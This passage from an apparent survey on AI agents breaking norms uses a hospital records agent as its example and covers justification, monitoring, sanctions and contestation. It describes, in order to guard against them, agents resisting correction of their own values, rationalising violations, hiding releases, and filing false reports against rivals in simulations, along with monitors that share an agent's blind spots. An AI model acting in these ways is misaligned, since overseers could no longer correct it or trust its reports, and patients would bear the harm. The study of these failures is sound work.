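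The decision also depends on how the agent ranks its values. Bench-Capon and Modgil admit that a driver who cares enough about progress would pull out in front of an oncoming car and hope it stopped. They would therefore take rankings from court decisions and from the fables and parables a society uses to teach its values. They reject learning rankings from large collections of cases, because a learned pattern gets its authority from how often it occurs, whereas a single court ruling can establish an important exception. A hospital could use its ethics committee's past rulings in the same way.

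Court rulings and stories may support several acceptable rankings, and Bench-Capon and Modgil think some variety among agents may be useful. In a hospital, that variety would mean that two patients in the same position got different treatment depending on which agent answered the phone. The hospital should choose and publish one ranking, and rule out any that puts its own convenience above a patient's privacy. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite a similar test of moral behaviour, that nobody should put their own minor interests above other people's more important ones.

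### Reasons that courts have accepted

A patient who accepts the ranking may still doubt that an agent should act on it. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, look to the courts for the kinds of reason that can justify breaking a norm. They argue that court cases are better evidence than surveys or invented stories, because the stakes are real and lawyers contest the details for days or weeks. They identify four grounds and illustrate each with a self-driving car:

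- The interests of the person the agent serves. The car crosses a solid line to avoid an accident that might injure its passenger.
- That person's values. The car drives without headlights at night, so that nosy neighbours can't tell when the passenger comes and goes.
- The public interest. The car blocks another vehicle from merging so that an ambulance can get through.
- Protest. The car blocks a foreign dignitary's path to draw attention to human-rights abuses.

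As the headlights show, having one of these grounds is not enough. Singh and Singh therefore test each deviation against three claims adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The objective claim is that the facts are as the agent says, the subjective claim is that the agent sincerely believed them, and the practical claim is that the action fitted its context. Ideally a deviation passes all three:

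| Claim | Question about the release | Evidence that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Was a treating clinician calling about an unconscious patient who needed a drug that night? | The ward has no such doctor |
| Subjective | Did the agent believe this when it released the list? | The agent's log marks the caller as probably false |
| Practical | Was releasing the list a sensible response? | The doctor could wait an hour, and a call-back takes two minutes |

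Each claim can fail by itself. If a skilled impostor fooled the agent, the agent was sincere but wrong about the facts. If the caller was a real doctor but the agent had concluded otherwise and released the list anyway, the facts only happened to justify the release. Even if the facts and the belief were right, the release could still have been a poor choice, because the agent could have answered a narrower question, such as whether the patient was allergic to a particular drug. The subjective claim is the hardest to test with a language model, because a belief the model writes in its log may not be what led it to act.

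Two of the American cases are close to the hospital's. In *Jaffee v. Redmond*, a therapist withheld notes of sessions with a police officer who had shot and killed someone. The trial judge indicated that the jury should have seen the notes, but the Supreme Court protected them. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. The therapist had warned campus police but not Tarasoff or her parents. California's Supreme Court held that her parents could sue over the failure to warn. Confidentiality is therefore strong but gives way to imminent danger. Releasing the allergy list seems easier to defend than warning someone in Tarasoff's position, because it protects the person whose confidence the agent breaks.

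That defence requires the agent to be acting for the patient. Singh and Singh's first ground concerns the people an agent directly represents or assists, but the doctor is the one using the records agent that night, and helping the doctor is a poor answer to the patient's complaint. The hospital's policy should say that the agent may break N1 only for the patient's benefit, and the hospital should then show that the patient did benefit.

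*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* also bears on the doctor who wants the whole record just in case. Railway workers helped a man onto a moving train, and he dropped a package of fireworks, which exploded and brought a scale down on a woman further along the platform. New York's highest court found the railway not liable, because the workers could not have foreseen the injury. Singh and Singh infer that an agent has no duty to break a norm if the harm from following it is unforeseeable or too loosely connected to that choice. A doctor about to inject a drug can foresee a reaction to it, but a benefit from some unknown entry in the record is much more remote.

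The legal evidence has gaps. Singh and Singh split the first ground in two, according to whether people act for themselves or for a client. The resulting five grounds and the three claims make fifteen combinations, and Singh and Singh found court cases for only about half of them. They also use *Masterpiece Cakeshop*, about a baker who refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, to show that personal values do not excuse discrimination, but the US Supreme Court ruled for the baker because a state commission had shown hostility to his religion. Singh and Singh acknowledge that their cases and theories come from Western democracies and that personal interest may count for less elsewhere.

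They turn each ground into an argumentation scheme. The scheme for clients has two premises, that the agent ought to protect its client's interest and that breaking norm N is one way to do so, and concludes that the agent should break N. The three claims supply its critical questions. The scheme needs at least one more question, whether the agent could have protected the client without breaking N. The practical claim covers this in principle, but a reviewer working through a list could easily forget to ask it.

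### May the agent break the norm, or must it?

A ranking of values identifies the agent's best option but does not show whether the agent had to break a norm or was merely allowed to. The patient has more grounds for complaint if the agent was merely allowed to. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction by formalising a theory from the philosopher Chris Tucker.

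In this theory, a reason can have two kinds of weight. Its justifying weight is how far it pushes an option towards being permissible. Its requiring weight is how far it pushes the alternatives towards being impermissible. When two options compete, the first is permissible if

justifying weight for the first ≥ requiring weight for the second.

An option is permissible overall if it passes this test against every alternative.

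In Tucker's example, you can save a child trapped in a burning building only by suffering severe burns. Saving the child has a justifying weight of 100 and a requiring weight of 100, because a life is at stake. Standing by has a justifying weight of 500 and no requiring weight, because it avoids the burns. Both options are permissible because each one's justifying weight is at least as great as the other's requiring weight (100 against 0, and 500 against 100). If each reason had only one weight, 500 would outweigh 100, and saving the child would look like a mistake.

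Yu and colleagues turn each option into an argument, which attacks another option if it makes that option impermissible. The permissible options are the ones that nothing attacks. Here are the agent's options with some invented weights, written as justifying weight followed by requiring weight:

| Options compared | Reason for the first | Reason for the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List or nothing | Safety: 8, 6 | Privacy of the list: 3, 2 | Releasing nothing is impermissible, since 3 < 6 |
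| List or whole record | Privacy of the rest: 5, 5 | Saves a second call: 1, 0 | Releasing the whole record is impermissible, since 1 < 5 |
| Whole record or nothing | Safety: 8, 6 | Privacy of the record: 7, 6 | Both are permissible |

The allergy list is the only option that is not beaten in any comparison, so the agent must release it and nothing else. The list and the whole record are no longer tied, because in this model a reason supports one option over a particular alternative, and safety is no reason to prefer the whole record to the list.

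Suppose instead that the doctor could safely use a different drug. The patient's safety still justifies the release but requires it less strongly, so its justifying weight might be 8 and its requiring weight 2. Releasing nothing has a justifying weight of 3, which is at least as great as that requiring weight, so it is now permissible too, and the agent may either break N1 or follow it.

Yu and colleagues add a way to choose between permissible options, which they illustrate with a judge deciding custody of a child. The child's closer bond with the father has weights of 7 and 3, and the better schools near the mother have weights of 6 and 2. Either parent may have custody, but the father passes the test by 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother by 6 − 3 = 3, so the judge should choose the father. By the same rule, the agent would release the list even when the doctor had another drug, because releasing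 it passes by 6 and withholding it by only 1. A cautious hospital could omit this step and let the agent break N1 only if keeping it was impermissible.

The model can also leave an agent with no permissible option. Yu and colleagues prove that two options never rule each other out if every reason has at least as much justifying weight as requiring weight. If some reasons have more requiring weight, two options can rule each other out, and the agent then faces a real dilemma. The weights are no easier to defend than the other numbers discussed so far, and Yu and colleagues describe those in their custody example as illustrative. But the model does let the patient ask more precisely whether the emergency required the release or only justified it.

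### Putting the justification into words

The hospital has to justify the release to the patient as well as explain it. *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (Letia and Groza, 2013) gives the example of a seller who misses a deadline. The seller can explain the delay by pointing to a late supplier, but only a normative reason, such as an emergency, can justify it. The buyer can then ask why the situation counted as an emergency.

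Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues built a system that produces such answers from an agent's rules (*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, 2019). Their example is a robot shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, when it can afford only one. One rule requires the robot to leave the shop with everything the person wants, and a stronger rule forbids it to leave with anything it has not bought. It buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

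When someone asks why the robot did something, the system looks for another course of action in which the robot did not do it. There are four possible answers:

- The question is mistaken, because the robot did not do that.
- No alternative was possible.
- An alternative was possible and would have been equally good.
- An alternative was possible but would have broken more important rules.

The person can then ask what the alternative was, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. If the person asks why the robot did not leave with both items, it answers that it could have done so only by taking the glasses without paying, and that this is worse than leaving without the watch. Similarly, the records agent could tell the patient that if it had waited for consent, the doctor would have given the injection without knowing about the allergies, and that this is worse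 than disclosing the list.

The system never gives a fifth answer, that an alternative would have been better. It does not look for mistakes because Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot has already found the best course of action under its rules. They also assume that the result of every action is certain. An agent that answers complaints cannot rely on either assumption, because some complaints will be right. The hospital should have separate software or a person search for better alternatives, using what the agent knew at the time.

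Kasenberg and colleagues tested their explanations on 89 people recruited online. Each person read five short dialogues in one of three versions. One had the full explanations in ordinary English. Another had vague replies, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules. The third had the full content but left the rules as awkward, half-translated formulas. After each dialogue, the participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with three statements:

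| Statement | Effect of the version read | Full explanation against vague replies | Full explanation against formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what the robot is trying to communicate | F(2,86) = 14.26, p < .001 | Higher, p < .001 | Higher, p < .001 |
| I understand how the robot makes decisions | F(2,86) = 16.82, p < .001 | Higher, p = .001 | Higher, p < .001 |
| I trust the robot to obey norms in a principled way | F(2,86) = 5.70, p = .005 | No significant difference, p = .060 | Higher, p = .004 |

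People thought they understood the robot better when it named the rules and the alternative. The full explanation did not raise trust significantly more than the vague replies did, so the evidence on trust is weaker than Kasenberg and colleagues suggest when they say the study confirmed their hypotheses. The study measured whether people felt they understood the robot, but did not test whether they could predict what it would do next.

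For contestability, more trust is not always better. A good justification should make the patient more willing to accept a sound release, and a bad one should make an unsound release easier to spot. A test would need both kinds of case, but the robot in this study always acted correctly under its rules. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, by Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, provides some evidence that people do tell justifications apart. Earlier experiments had found that people suspect hidden risks or bad intentions when someone makes an overly generous offer, such as a cookie with two dollars, without explaining it well. The person or robot making the offer said they had eaten cookies with friends, which is strange for a robot to say. Lebrun and colleagues repeated the set-up and concluded that plausible explanations reduce these suspicions. But a plausible explanation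 can be false, and a language model can easily produce one that had nothing to do with its decision.

People may also hold agents to different norms from staff. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments, with 316 people in total, on how people judge humans and robots in a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. People more strongly expected the robot to make the sacrifice, and blamed it more than a human if it did not. If this carries over to hospitals, patients might blame an agent more than a night clerk for following N1 while someone came to harm. But a phone call about allergies is very different from that dilemma, so the hospital should ask its own patients before relying on this finding.

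### The danger of letting agents break norms

All of this assumes that the agent can tell when breaking a norm is right. Even a very accurate agent may be wrong most of the times it breaks one. Suppose that 1,000 callers a month ask for records without the patient's consent, and that 10 of them have a real emergency. The agent recognises all 10 and mistakes 2% of the other calls for emergencies. It will break N1 about 30 times a month, and about 20 of those will be mistakes. The proportion could be worse in practice, because impostors who learn that the agent makes exceptions for emergencies will claim to have one.

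A hospital might accept even this record, since refusing all 30 callers could kill some of the 10 patients with real emergencies. Accepting the same record would be reckless for a norm whose mistaken violation could do far more harm than keeping it. This is the argument for fixed limits, such as the rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* that no user or developer can override the ban on helping someone make a bomb. Even if someone had an excellent reason to ask, a model could not reliably distinguish that person from everyone who would invent such a reason, and a single mistake could kill many people.

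An agent can also rationalise by settling on an action and then finding values to support it. Bench-Capon and Modgil's method allows this, as their treatment of Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper shows. The ant stores food all summer while the grasshopper sings, and in winter the ant refuses to share. If refusing promotes only the ant's pleasure and the grasshopper dies, it is hard to defend. If refusing promotes justice, because the grasshopper chose not to work, the ant has a respectable case. But if the ant enjoyed the singing, justice requires it to give the grasshopper food in return. The verdict changes each time, although the actions open to the ant stay the same, and a language model could write all three versions in seconds. Bench-Capon and Modgil use the fable to show how such reasoning can develop, and they allow agents to argue about which values an action promotes.

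One of Singh and Singh's examples, in which a volunteer who helps poor people apply for loans overstates a client's income, is open to the same abuse. The lie may harm the client if the aim is to get them an expensive house. Singh and Singh say that it may pass all three tests if the aim is to make up for the bank's bias against minorities, but the volunteer would have to know that the bank was biased, and by how much. An agent that accepted this reason could use it on every form it filled in, for as long as nobody checked. Copies of that agent can repeat the same mistake across thousands of clients, far more than the few a human volunteer would affect.

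The objection is strongest for norms that let people correct the agent. Suppose the records agent has come to rank the doctor's convenience above privacy. Correcting that ranking is a mistake by the ranking's own standard, so the agent seems to have a good reason to resist. If an agent may break a norm whenever its own reasoning favours doing so, the norm gives no protection against faults in that reasoning. Developers therefore train models to let the people responsible for them correct or stop them, even when a model can produce an argument against it.

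Bench-Capon and Modgil answer that fixed rules fail too, as when bollards around a park keep out an ambulance. They accept that removing forbidden actions can work in a closed system simple enough for designers to model every situation, but think it does not suit agents in the open world. This is a good reason not to fix every norm, but a weaker argument against fixing a few whose violation would be catastrophic or that keep the agent under human control. Mistakes from a rigid rule are also easier to find and repair, because the rule gives the same result each time and someone can add the missing exception.

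### Limiting when an agent may deviate

One way to limit the danger is to let an agent deviate only towards caution. It could refuse an instruction it was supposed to follow, but never take a forbidden action. This works well when doing nothing is safe, for instance if someone tells the agent to delete a patient's record. In the case of the doctor's call, however, withholding the list protects privacy but puts the patient at risk. A strict version of the rule would let the agent break N2 but never N1, and the patient might die of an allergic reaction. The hospital would do better to require caution in how the agent deviates. If the agent has to break N1, it should release as little information as necessary, to the most thoroughly checked recipient, and wait as long as is safe for the patient before doing so.

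If there is time, the agent can also ask a person first. Singh and Singh suggest human intervention for difficult cases, and in the example with 1,000 callers a duty manager would hear only about 30 requests a month, roughly one a night. If the manager stopped nine in ten of the mistaken releases and none of the sound ones, the agent would make 10 justified disclosures a month and about 2 wrong ones. The manager would need to hear the case for refusing as well as the agent's reasons, because anyone who hears only the agent's account will tend to approve the request. The hospital must also decide in advance what the agent should do if the manager doesn't answer. It could let the agent release the list without approval only if the ward has confirmed the caller and waiting would put the patient in danger.

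Finally, the agent should report every deviation, with the norm it broke, its reasons and the alternatives it rejected. The hospital can then count how many deviations were mistakes, and withdraw the permission to deviate if there were too many. If a deviation keeps recurring and proves sound, the hospital can make it a written exception. The duty to report must be one of the fixed norms, since an agent that could break it for a good reason could also hide its worst decisions.

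Reporting also depends on the difference between an exception and a violation. An agent that has misread N1, or wrongly concluded that an exception applies, will not think it has violated the norm and so will see nothing to report. The duty to report should therefore depend on a fact that software can detect without the agent's judgment. N3 already has this form, because it applies whenever the agent discloses a record without consent, whether or not the agent believes it broke N1.

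## Monitoring compliance and responding to violations

An agent's report of its own deviation is useful only if someone else checks it and can act on it. In research on normative multi-agent systems, this is the job of an institution, which may consist of people, software or both. The institution publishes the norms, observes what agents do and decides whether an agent has broken a norm. It can then sanction the agent, excuse it or revise the norm.

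### Why the agent should not do all the checking

Agents can do some monitoring themselves. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) propose language-model agents that check their goals, plans and actions against written norms, in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*. In one example, a badly configured library causes a coding agent to log users' IP addresses. The agent's monitor detects the breach of a privacy norm and redacts the addresses. Such a check is fast, but Dam and colleagues have not yet tested it, and it would probably miss breaches caused by the agent's own misreading of a norm.

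An institution also has to deal with agents it did not build and cannot inspect. Noriega, in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, assumes only that agents can communicate and have a lasting identity, and makes no assumptions about their intentions. The hospital is in much the same position if it buys its records agent from a supplier.

### A fish auction and a late payment

Noriega's model is the fish auction in Blanes, a port in Catalonia. An auctioneer calls out falling prices for a box of fish until a buyer says "mine", which commits the buyer to pay. The auction house, which has already checked the buyer's credit, collects the money and pays the fishermen, so neither side has to trust the other.

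An electronic institution does the same for software agents. In the version Noriega's group built, a program called a governor stands between each agent and the rest of the auction. It passes on only the messages the rules allow at that point, controls when the agent may move to another stage, and keeps track of what the agent owes. This approach, called regimentation, works well for auctions, but Noriega doubts that it suits medical protocols, because physicians need room to deal with unprecedented cases.

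A governor also depends on facts from outside the system. It can check that a buyer said "mine", but someone has to make sure the label on the box matches the fish. It could check that the records agent had entered "treating clinician" before releasing a list, but it could not check who was on the phone.

If agents can break norms, the institution needs a monitor to detect violations. In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues give the example of a buyer who accepts an order and whose finance department must then pay the supplier within seven days. The monitor needs an observable event that counts as payment. If it relies on the supplier to report the money's arrival, the supplier can stay silent and get the finance department sanctioned unfairly. The finance department, in turn, could report a payment it hadn't made. Modgil and colleagues therefore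 have the parties agree in advance what counts as payment and which observer they trust to report it. In this example, the observer could report when the money is in the supplier's account.

The monitor represents each norm as a small network of states and moves between them as observations arrive. For N3, the duty to notify comes into force when a record leaves the hospital without consent. The monitor marks the duty as fulfilled if a notice arrives within a day, and as violated if the day ends without one. N3 also needs a definition of what counts as notifying an unconscious patient. If a message in the patient's online account is enough, the hospital could comply with N3 while the patient learned nothing for a week. The patient cannot negotiate this definition at the time, so the hospital should settle it beforehand with people who represent patients.

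Modgil and colleagues built a proof of concept for aerospace contracts, in which the monitor also gives basic explanations of violations. The hospital would need such explanations too, because if the agent wrote the notice and the mail system lost it, sanctioning the agent would not fix the problem.

### Four kinds of disobedience

Finding a violation does not settle what to do about it. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, define disobedience as intentional norm violation and divide it into four types:

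- In a direct violation, an agent breaks a norm for some gain and hopes that nobody notices. A driverless taxi speeds along an empty road to arrive sooner.
- In a justified exception, it has a reason that should spare it the sanction. The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care.
- In civil disobedience, it breaks a norm openly in order to get the norm changed. Activists post images of breasts on a platform that bans them, because the ban also removes videos about checking for cancer.
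- In trolling, the violation has no purpose beyond being seen and punished. A car always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants to show that fines do not matter to the rich.

The types differ in whether the agent is willing to be seen, what it expects by way of sanction, and what reasons it offers:

| Type | Willing to be seen? | Attitude to the sanction | Reason offered | Institution's response |
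|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | No | Wants to avoid it | No justification | Sanction the agent and audit the monitoring |
| Justified exception | Indifferent | Expects none | Why it should not face a sanction | Waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Yes | Accepts it | Why the norm should change | Sanction the agent and send the protest to those who review the norms |
| Trolling | Yes | Wants it | None | Sanction the agent and keep the case out of that review |

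When an agent violates a norm unintentionally, it offers an excuse, such as not knowing about the norm. The institution responds more mildly than it would to disobedience and tries to make its norms clearer.

Every observed event goes through three stages:

1. Monitoring. The institution opens a case, works out which norms applied, and checks whether the agent broke any of them. If information is missing or inconsistent, it tries to complete the file. It then checks the agent's reasons against the evidence. If a justification holds up and the enforcement policy allows a waiver, the case is a justified exception.
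2. Assessment. The institution sorts the remaining breaches. A valid excuse makes a breach unintentional. Civil disobedience requires a public declaration, a valid explanation, an explicit protest and readiness to accept the sanction. Trolling requires a public declaration without reasons, together with signs such as boasting and evidence that the agent wants the sanction. Everything else is a direct violation.
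3. Response. The institution follows the route for that type. If it later changes the classification, it records the change.

Slavkovik and colleagues keep the norms separate from the enforcement policy, which specifies what sanctions apply and when to waive them. A waiver therefore leaves the breach on record. This matters to the patient because a hospital that deleted excused breaches could say its agent had never broken N1.

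### Classifying the release of the allergy list

If the hospital has not ranked N1 and N2, the release is a justified exception, as long as the emergency was real and the policy allows a waiver. The agent did not hide the release, and it cites the patient's safety as a reason not to be sanctioned. If the hospital has ranked N2 above N1, the monitor resolves the conflict before it looks for breaches, so it records the release as compliant. Either way, failing to notify the patient in time would be a separate breach of N3.

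The scheme can put an honest mistake in the same category as a deliberate leak. Suppose the agent believes an impostor who claims to be a doctor, and offers the emergency as its justification. The justification fails when the ward reports that it has no such doctor. Because the agent has not offered an excuse, the case becomes a direct violation unless someone relabels its reason as an excuse. Whenever a justification fails, the hospital should reconsider whether the agent made an honest mistake.

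The scheme is also lenient about concealment. The table associates hiding with direct violations, but an exception can count as justified whether or not the agent disclosed what it did. An agent that concealed a release for a month could still get a waiver if it gave a good justification once someone found out. The hospital could prevent this by refusing a waiver for any release that the agent did not report promptly.

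Sanctions need some adaptation for software. A fine has no effect on a records agent unless its supplier pays it, and a language model may not respond to a threatened penalty as a rational person would. The hospital could instead require a person to approve the agent's next disclosures, or remove its access to records. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) proposes a language in which programmers write sanctions explicitly alongside norms. Writing sanctions this way would also let a patient see which one was supposed to follow a breach.

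The four types come from conceptual analysis, and Slavkovik and colleagues report no experiment. They argue that a toy system in a narrow domain would have taught them no more about the scheme's weaknesses. But even a small study could show whether two reviewers with the same file choose the same type. Agreement is doubtful where the choice depends on an agent's intentions. Slavkovik and colleagues also assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and they leave appeals to future work.

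### Language models as monitors

A language model could do some of the monitoring, because it can read a transcript that nobody has translated into logic. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models on 30 short stories and comic-strip versions of them. The stories covered five familiar norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm appeared in six versions. In two, a character followed the norm, with or without praise. In three, a character broke it and got no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, a bystander also punished the people who had failed to object.

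The models answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone broke it. Two of the researchers had agreed on the correct answers.

| Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.41% |
| LLaMa-4 Maverick | 92% | 76.66% |
| Average of all five models | 95.33% | 83.58% |

Some comics may have been unclear, but that does not explain the whole gap, because two outside evaluators, who each judged the comics for one norm, agreed with the researchers on 95.83% of the answers. The models did worst on the version in which a bystander punished others for failing to punish. Their median accuracy on it was 75% across text and images, compared with 95.8% for ordinary violations. A hospital needs this kind of reasoning to check whether its staff act on the violations the monitor finds.

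Newer models would probably score higher on these stories. The test is also easier than monitoring a records agent, because the norms are common knowledge and each story contains the facts needed to judge it. A transcript of the doctor's call does not show whether the patient had consented in advance or whether the caller was a doctor. The monitor would have to look up both.

### When agents report one another

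A large system may have too many actions for a central monitor to check. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proposes incentives for agents to monitor each other, and treats accidental violations separately from those that benefit the violator. But agents can also make false reports.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied this in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Half the agents were good and half were bad. Some of the bad ones were models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned agents filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate,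 probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

Having a small language model check each report helped in nearly every setting, but false reporters could simply try again. Removing anyone whose report failed the check was too harsh on honest mistakes, and in one setting it did worse than chance. The most consistent method gave each reporter a reputation:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

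where v is the number of valid reports, f is the number of false ones and k sets the size of the penalty. An agent starts at 2/3. If k is 3, one false report lowers its reputation to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. Ten valid reports after that would raise it only to about 0.55. Reports from agents with low reputations count for less in deciding whether to run a check. This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent.

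The hospital could use such scores for its billing and scheduling agents if they reported on the records agent, but it should not use them for patients. Few patients will complain often enough to restore their score after a mistaken complaint, so the hospital may discount a later complaint that is right.

### Learning a norm that nobody has stated

In the cases so far, the institution publishes its norms, but workplaces also have unwritten ones. A newcomer has to infer these from what others do and how they react to violations.

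*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, discussed difficult exam questions with two agents that already followed a hidden norm. They replied only "No response" if its last message broke the norm, and otherwise shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. The 48 norms were arbitrary, such as including a tick symbol or replacing "and" with "drendal", so that the model could not know them from training. Each run had 50 questions with three rounds of discussion, and the newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more over time.

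A newcomer agent with only a memory of its last ten discussions largely failed to follow the norms, even with a Claude Sonnet model. The researchers then added a module that analyzed past discussions and edited the newcomer's messages. Compliance averaged 68.5% when Gemma 4 31B ran the module, but only about 35% with Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano. Norms that required inserting a symbol or fixed phrase were the easiest, with 60.8% compliance, while those that required using a word an exact number of times averaged 17.2%.

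Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need a separate component for learning norms. The comparison does not quite establish this, because the modules were told to match the community's patterns or work out its rule, while the memory-only newcomer's instructions never mentioned a hidden norm. Some of the improvement may have come from knowing that there was something to look for.

Wynn and colleagues have stronger evidence about imitation. In another test, the established agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the module also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message. The researchers then made copying a disadvantage by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the established agents habits such as opening with a sonnet. Preschool children copy fewer unnecessary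 actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but the models kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and compliance fell by more than half.

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar limits in newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A newcomer agent moved around a simulated place such as a café, where a red X marked any agent that broke a hidden norm. After 200 steps, it had to apply what it had learned to new tasks there and in an unfamiliar place. The best language model finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of trials. Models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but learned little from watching others comply or be sanctioned.

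A records agent that learned this way might have to disclose several patients' records wrongly before it learned N1. It might also copy the habits of night staff who skip the call-back. The hospital should therefore state its important norms explicitly and leave only harmless conventions for the agent to learn.

### False exceptions and shared blind spots

Once agents know that an emergency earns a waiver, they have a reason to claim an emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues require, at a minimum, that a justification be relevant, fit the recorded account and not conflict with reliable evidence. A false claim can pass this test if there is no evidence either way. For example, if the agent's own notes are the only record of the call, nothing will contradict its statement that the doctor described an emergency. The hospital should require supporting evidence from a source the agent cannot edit,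 such as a recording or the ward's admission record.

A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the agent. In the earlier example, the agent wrongly releases records to 20 callers a month. If a monitor missed one in ten of these, and its errors were independent of the agent's, 2 would go undetected. But if it ran on the same model and read the same transcripts, the callers who persuaded the agent would probably persuade the monitor too, and it could miss nearly all 20. Using a different model may help, but a monitor that checks different evidence is safer. The hospital could also have staff pose as impostors in test calls and count how many wrongful releases the monitor catches.

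Some actions leave no direct record. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) gives methods for reconstructing unobserved actions from observed ones. If part of a call recording was missing, but the agent opened an allergy list during the call and the caller then thanked it for the information, the monitor could infer that the agent had disclosed the allergies. The monitor should mark this as an inference so that the patient and the hospital can dispute it.

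### Revising norms from recorded violations

Even a perfect monitor would enforce a bad norm. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) assumes perfect monitoring and describes a supervising system that monitors agents, sanctions violations and decides which norms to revise. In Slavkovik and colleagues' approach, the people who review the norms receive only protests, but they should also see any waiver that the hospital keeps granting. Modgil and colleagues suggest using explanations of violations to amend norms so that they allow for exceptional circumstances.

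The hospital needs to record the facts of each case, the agent's reason and the reviewer's finding so that it can test a proposed exception on past cases. Suppose a month's records include 10 justified releases and 20 mistaken ones. An exception for any caller who describes an emergency would cover all 30. One that also required confirmation from the ward and an admission record showing that the patient was unconscious might cover 9 of the justified releases and 1 of the mistaken ones. The hospital could adopt the narrower exception and keep reviewing the other cases individually.

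Software could search for such rules, but *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that finding a norm that classifies every recorded case correctly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large problems. A perfect fit may also be undesirable, because the software might capture the tenth justified release by adding a condition that happened to be true only of that call. The paper does not cover norms that tolerate some errors, which it leaves to future work.

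A file of violations also omits the calls on which the agent obeyed N1 and a patient came to harm. If the hospital revises its norms from violations alone, it will learn which releases were mistakes but not which refusals were. It should therefore also review a sample of refusals, and have people approve every change to the norms. Without that approval, an agent that repeatedly broke N1 by making the same doubtful exception, and received waivers from a lenient monitor, could in effect change the norm.

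## Receiving a challenge, answering it and changing the decision

A review of the agent's records will miss anything they don't contain. The patient may know, for instance, that the doctor named on the call left the ward months ago, so the hospital also needs a way to receive objections and act on them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends clear rules on who may object, an easy way to file, a notice of rights in plain language, and support for the people affected. The notice that N3 requires is the obvious place to explain how to object. It can also state what the agent released, to whom and under which norm.

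### Moves, replies and commitments

A dialogue protocol sets the rules of a dispute: what each side may say, which replies each move allows, and when the dispute ends. In 2006 Prakken published a protocol for persuasion dialogues, in which two sides try to resolve a difference of opinion. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, apply a version of it to debates in ordinary language. It has six moves:

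| Move | Typical replies | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Ask why p, claim the opposite, concede p, question p | Adds p |
| Ask why p | Give reasons for p, retract p | None |
| Give reasons for p | Ask why, concede or question any of the reasons | Adds p and the reasons |
| Question p | Claim p, claim the opposite, retract p | None |
| Concede p | None | Adds p |
| Retract p | None | Removes p |

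A side's commitments are the statements it has made or conceded and has not withdrawn. The protocol keeps them in a record that both sides can see. A side need not believe its commitments, but when asked, it has to defend or withdraw them. The hospital therefore can't tell the patient that the agent rang the ward and later tell a reviewer that there was no time to ring.

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) also lets each side build a refutation from the other's commitments. This would help the patient, who has no records. Suppose the hospital has said that the agent released the list 40 seconds into the call and that calling the ward back takes two minutes. The patient can combine these statements to argue that the agent did not call the ward back before releasing the list.

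The patient's main objection, C, doesn't fit the table well. It undercuts the hospital's argument without denying its reasons, but the typical replies to a set of reasons challenge only those reasons. The hospital could add a move for undercutting an argument, or it could be required to state the missing link, "a name and a ward are enough to identify a caller", as a separate reason, so that the patient could ask why.

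### The patient's objection, with and without a record

Suppose the hospital claims that the release was justified and the patient asks why. The hospital replies that a treating clinician needed the list in an emergency. The patient concedes the emergency but asks why the hospital thinks the caller was a treating clinician. The hospital says that the caller gave a clinician's name and ward, and that these are enough. The patient asks why they are enough if nobody checked.

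In one version of the case, the agent rang the switchboard at 2.10 and released the list at 2.14, according to the log. The hospital can answer with D, that the switchboard confirmed the caller. If the patient concedes this and has no other objection, the release stands. The patient can instead reply with E, that the switchboard confirmed only that a doctor of that name works on the ward. The hospital then needs to show more, perhaps that the switchboard put the agent through to the ward and the same doctor came to the phone. A log entry from 2.30, after the release, might show that the caller was genuine, but not that the agent had checked before the release.

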